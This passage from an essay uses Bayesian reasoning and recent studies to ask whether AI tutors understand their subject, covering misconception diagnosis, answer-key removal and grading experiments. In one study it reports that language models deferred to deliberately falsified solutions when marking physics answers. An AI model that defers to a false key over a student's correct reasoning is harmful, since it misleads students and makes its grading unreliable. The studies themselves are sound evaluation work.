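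P(U | G) = P(G | U) × P(U) / [P(G | U) × P(U) + P(G | not U) × P(not U)]

Suppose, for illustration, that 30 of 100 tutors understand their subject, so P(U), the probability that a tutor understands, is 0.3. A tutor that understands the subject produces a learning gain with probability 0.6, and one that doesn't produces a gain with probability 0.5, because practice and supplied answers help in both cases. Gains would then come from 18 of the 30 tutors that understand and 35 of the 70 that don't. The probability that a tutor understands its subject given that it produced a gain, P(U | G), is therefore 18/53, or about 0.34.

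Now suppose a harder test, which a tutor passes with probability 0.8 if it understands the subject and 0.1 if it doesn't.

| Result | Probability if the tutor understands | Probability if it does not | Probability of understanding afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students gain | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.34 |
| Students do not gain | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.26 |
| The tutor passes the harder test | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.77 |
| The tutor fails the harder test | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

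A failed trial provides about as little evidence as a successful one. It lowers the probability that the tutor understands its subject from 0.30 to 0.26, because tutors that do understand often fail to produce gains too. Most students in the Khanmigo trial rarely wrote to the tutor, and even a tutor that understood fractions perfectly would not have helped a student who never asked about them.

The result depends most on how often tutors without understanding produce gains. If they did so only 5 per cent of the time, a gain would raise the probability of understanding to 0.84. But AutoTutor taught students successfully by comparing their words with a script, so 5 per cent is probably too low.

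Many successful trials could in principle add up to strong evidence. With the numbers in the table, each independent success multiplies the odds of understanding by 1.2, while passing the harder test multiplies them by 8, so it would take twelve successes to match one pass. If supplied answers explain the gain in one trial, they may also explain it in the next, so real trials are not fully independent.

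People will also disagree about the starting probability. Someone persuaded by Searle that no program can understand anything would set it at zero, and then no result could raise it.

### When understanding is the best explanation

A defender of the tutor can instead argue that understanding best explains what the tutor did, even if students could have learned without its understanding. Suppose a tutor works without an answer key or a supervisor. One student thinks the heavy ball falls faster but hits the air harder, so the two balls land together. Another misunderstands how vaccines work, and a third misreads a graph of house prices. Nobody prepared the tutor for these mistakes, but each time it finds the source of the error and makes up a case that exposes it. It does this for months, in dozens of subjects.

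The students' own effort could explain why they learned, but not why the tutor's questions fitted their mistakes so well. A script could explain a few good questions, but to explain them all, its writers would have had to foresee every mistake. A critic could suppose that the tutor has a separate trick for each mistake, but would have to add more tricks for every new subject. It is simpler to suppose that the tutor grasps how the parts of each subject depend on one another. We credit human teachers with understanding for much the same reason.

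This argument works when the mistakes are new, nobody has supplied the answers, and someone has checked that the tutor's replies address the mistakes. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) is the closest large study. The researchers recruited students from all subjects for a paid study and analysed results from 2,383 of them. The lessons covered seven areas of mathematics and verbal reasoning from the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. Thirteen AI tutors with very short instructions each planned hour-long lessons based on the student's mistakes on a first test. The tutors wrote their own practice problems and answer keys, and no human checked their messages. Former GRE question writers wrote new questions for the tests, so the tutors could not have memorised them.

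Students with AI tutors gained about six percentage points more than a control group who spent the hour watching unrelated videos. Human tutors outperformed the AI tutors by an average of 0.58 points, well within the margin of about four points that Northcutt and colleagues counted as equivalent. This rules out supplied answer keys and human supervision as explanations of the gain.

The learning gain could have come from practice, because no group worked through GRE problems alone. Some models also produced gains like those of human tutors despite doing badly in separate assessments of their teaching. Northcutt and colleagues suspect that fast replies helped by encouraging students to write and practise more. If so, a quick tutor with a mediocre lesson plan can do as well as a slower tutor with a better plan, and we can't tell from the score which of them understands the subject better. The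 researchers published the sessions' data, so others can look for replies to unusual mistakes.

Even if the argument succeeds, it supports understanding only as an ability to explain, infer and handle new cases. Suppose one tutor has this ability and is aware of what its words mean, while another has the same ability and is aware of nothing. Both would ask the same questions, and their students would learn the same amount. The learning gain is therefore equally likely with or without awareness, so by Bayes' rule it does not change the probability that the tutor is aware. With a human teacher we infer both understanding and awareness, because we know from our own case that they occur together in people. Whether they also occur together in a language model is the point in dispute.

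### Removing the answers and planting wrong ones

A better test would change something that should affect a tutor that understands differently from one that doesn't. The simplest such change is to remove the answer key. A tutor that had been matching the student's words with the key should get much worse, while one that can work out the physics should manage without it.

Imran and Bulathwela (2026), in *The Correct Answer Trap*, did something like this with real answers to 15 maths questions, looking for students who get the right answer by a wrong method. One student works out (−8) − (−5) by subtracting 5 from 8 and adding a minus sign because the numbers are negative. The result, −3, is correct, so an answer key alone would not reveal the mistake. But the same method also gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), where the answer is 3.

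Gemma 4 26B, a fairly small model from Google, detected 84 per cent of these hidden mistakes when its prompt described the expected method. It detected just as many without the description, but wrongly flagged 25.4 per cent of the students whose reasoning was sound, compared with 18.0 per cent when it had the description. The rate of false alarms matters because a program that flagged every student would detect every mistake. The result suggests that the description helped the model recognise sound reasoning but was not the source of its ability to find flawed reasoning. The evidence is limited, because the test included only 61 hidden mistakes and two questions produced most of those in the whole collection.

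Giving a model a wrong solution is a harsher test. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) asked five models to mark GPT-3.5's answers to 1,151 physics questions from school exams and university textbooks. Human markers had already graded the answers. The models marked them first without a solution, then with the correct solution, then with a false one. DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the five models, made the false solutions by altering the correct ones, for example by changing a sign or making a number ten times too big or too small.

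| What the models received | Average error, as a share of the available marks |
|---|---|
| No solution | 0.127 |
| The correct solution | 0.083 |
| A false solution | 0.316 |

These figures are for the average of the five models' marks. Yeadon and colleagues conclude that the models deferred to the solution instead of judging the physics for themselves. But they instructed the models to compare each answer with the solution and be strict, and let them reply only with a number. A physics teacher who noticed that the solution was false could not have reported it either, and no human markers did the same task with false solutions as a comparison.

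The models also did not follow the false solutions completely. On questions where the human markers had given full marks, the models still awarded between about 40 and 71 per cent of the marks on average. A marker who only checked whether answers matched the false solutions would have given many of these correct answers no marks.

A tutor should be free to comment on a lesson's answer key. Suppose the key states that two carts of different mass speed up equally when pulled with equal force, and a student correctly answers that the heavier cart speeds up less. A tutor that tells her she is wrong is following the key, but one that agrees with her, explains why and points out the key's error has shown some understanding of the physics. It shows more if it can do the same with less familiar errors.

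### Giving students replies meant for someone else

Another experiment would test whether it matters that a reply fits the student's mistake. At some point in the lesson, half the students would get the tutor's reply to their own mistake, and the other half would get its reply to someone who had made a different one. If both halves learned equally well, the tutor's grasp of individual mistakes could not explain the gain. Garfinkel ran an extreme version of this experiment, using random yes-or-no answers, but he did not measure learning.

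Lee, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *MisconceptDialogue*, carried out a related experiment with simulated students. One language model played a student with a particular misconception in mathematics, and five small models took turns as the tutor. After five rounds of tutoring, the simulated student tried a new problem. Success was just as common when the researchers had told the tutor the wrong misconception:

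| What the tutor knew | Simulated students who succeeded |
|---|---|
| The student's actual misconception | 76.6% |
| A different misconception of the same general type | 80.8% |
| Nothing about the misconception | 78.5% |

The differences could easily be due to chance. Lee and colleagues think the tutors may have ignored the diagnosis, or the simulated student may have recovered after any reasonable tutoring, whatever the diagnosis. A third possibility, more favourable to the tutors, is that they read the student's messages carefully, noticed that the diagnosis was wrong and set it aside. To find out which happened, someone would have to check whether the replies addressed the real misconception or the false one.

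The success rates depended heavily on the scoring. In another part of the study, 42.1 per cent of simulated students succeeded when their final answers had to match the correct ones exactly, and 81.3 per cent of the same students succeeded when a language model judged whether they had understood. Human raters mostly agreed with the more generous scoring, but a gap that large is a reason to check how a study counted success before interpreting its results.

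Researchers can also remove information, rather than swap it, and see whether the tutor's reply changes. In *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?*, Borchers and Shou (2025) used 75 moments from algebra lessons in which parents helped their children. They removed the child's mistakes, correct steps or other details from the prompt and compared the models' suggestions. Of three models from 2024, only Llama3-70B changed its suggestions significantly when the mistakes were missing.

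This result is weak evidence either way. Borchers and Shou ran 15 such tests, so there was a roughly even chance that at least one would look significant by luck. But their method also counted a change only if it was larger than the typical difference between suggestions for randomly paired moments. A tutor could have adjusted its hint to the child's mistake in a small but useful way and still failed the test.

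### Testing whether tutors can diagnose mistakes

Researchers can also test directly how a model interprets a student's mistake. A teacher who understands both the subject and the student should be able to find where the student's reasoning went wrong, say what the student believes, and predict what they will do next.

Even the first of these proved hard for earlier models. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models struggled to locate a student's first wrong step even when they had a correct solution, but did much better with a corrected version of the student's own work. A standard solution may take a different route from the student's, so the model has to work out how the two relate before it can use one to check the other.

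The same study suggests that a model's general problem-solving ability has little to do with how well it finds errors. *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (2026) reports that GPT-4 and GPT-5 assessed solutions much better when they could solve the problem themselves, but even then they often missed the first error. These findings are compatible because the first compares different models, while the second compares each model's performance on different problems. Some problems may be easier both to solve and to check.

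Naming the misconception behind a mistake is a separate skill from noticing the mistake. Lee and colleagues asked their five models to pick the right misconception from a list of 55. The best model was correct 54.5 per cent of the time, compared with less than 2 per cent for guessing. The model that was best at telling wrong answers from right ones was the worst at picking the misconception. *Misconception Diagnosis From Student-Tutor Dialogue* (Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) proposed a method in which one model suggests misconceptions, those that best match the conversation are selected, and a second model ranks them. When Lee and colleagues tried a version of this, it helped the weakest model a lot but slightly reduced the accuracy of the best one.

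Asking several models for a diagnosis does not solve the problem if they share a bias. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) compared models' explanations of students' difficulties in maths tutoring with a reference set. The models' most common wrong diagnosis was a gap in conceptual understanding, whatever the true difficulty was. One student correctly stated two division facts before her message broke off mid-step. The models agreed that she had a conceptual gap, although there was not enough evidence for any diagnosis.

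Prediction is a more demanding test, because a vague diagnosis won't produce the right number. *MalruleLib* (Chen, Liu and Sonkar, 2026) showed nine models a single mistake and asked what the same student would answer to a differently worded problem. For example, a student who works out √(8² + 5²) as 8 + 5 = 13 should also think that walking 8 blocks east and 3 blocks north leaves her 11 blocks from where she started. The models predicted the student's answer correctly 40 per cent of the time, whereas they solved problems correctly 66 per cent of the time. Seeing the student's steps as well as her answer improved their predictions by 3 to 15 percentage points.

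Some of this difficulty has little to do with diagnosis. Three of the larger models averaged 49.3 per cent when they had to infer the student's rule and 47.5 per cent when the researchers told them the rule. They seem to have had trouble following a wrong rule consistently, perhaps because their training had rewarded right answers. A physicist who understands mechanics might also be bad at imitating a confused student.

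Human tutors often misjudge what their students believe, so a tutor can understand the subject and still fail a test of this kind. Suppose only 40 per cent of tutors that understand their subject would pass, along with 5 per cent of those that don't. If the probability that the tutor understands is again 0.3 at the start, a pass still raises it to 0.77, but a failure lowers it only to 0.21. A good diagnosis is therefore stronger evidence that a tutor understands the subject than a bad one is that it doesn't.

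A pass would be more convincing if researchers had made up the misconception. Chen and colleagues took all of theirs from research on real students, so the models' training data may have included them. Suppose researchers instruct a student to believe that a falling object's speed is divided by the number of pieces it consists of. She says that two balls tied together fall half as fast as one, and three a third as fast. The tutor should predict that she expects a ball glued together from four pieces to fall a quarter as fast as a solid one. It could then ask her how fast the ball would fall if the glue set so well that nobody could tell where the pieces meet.
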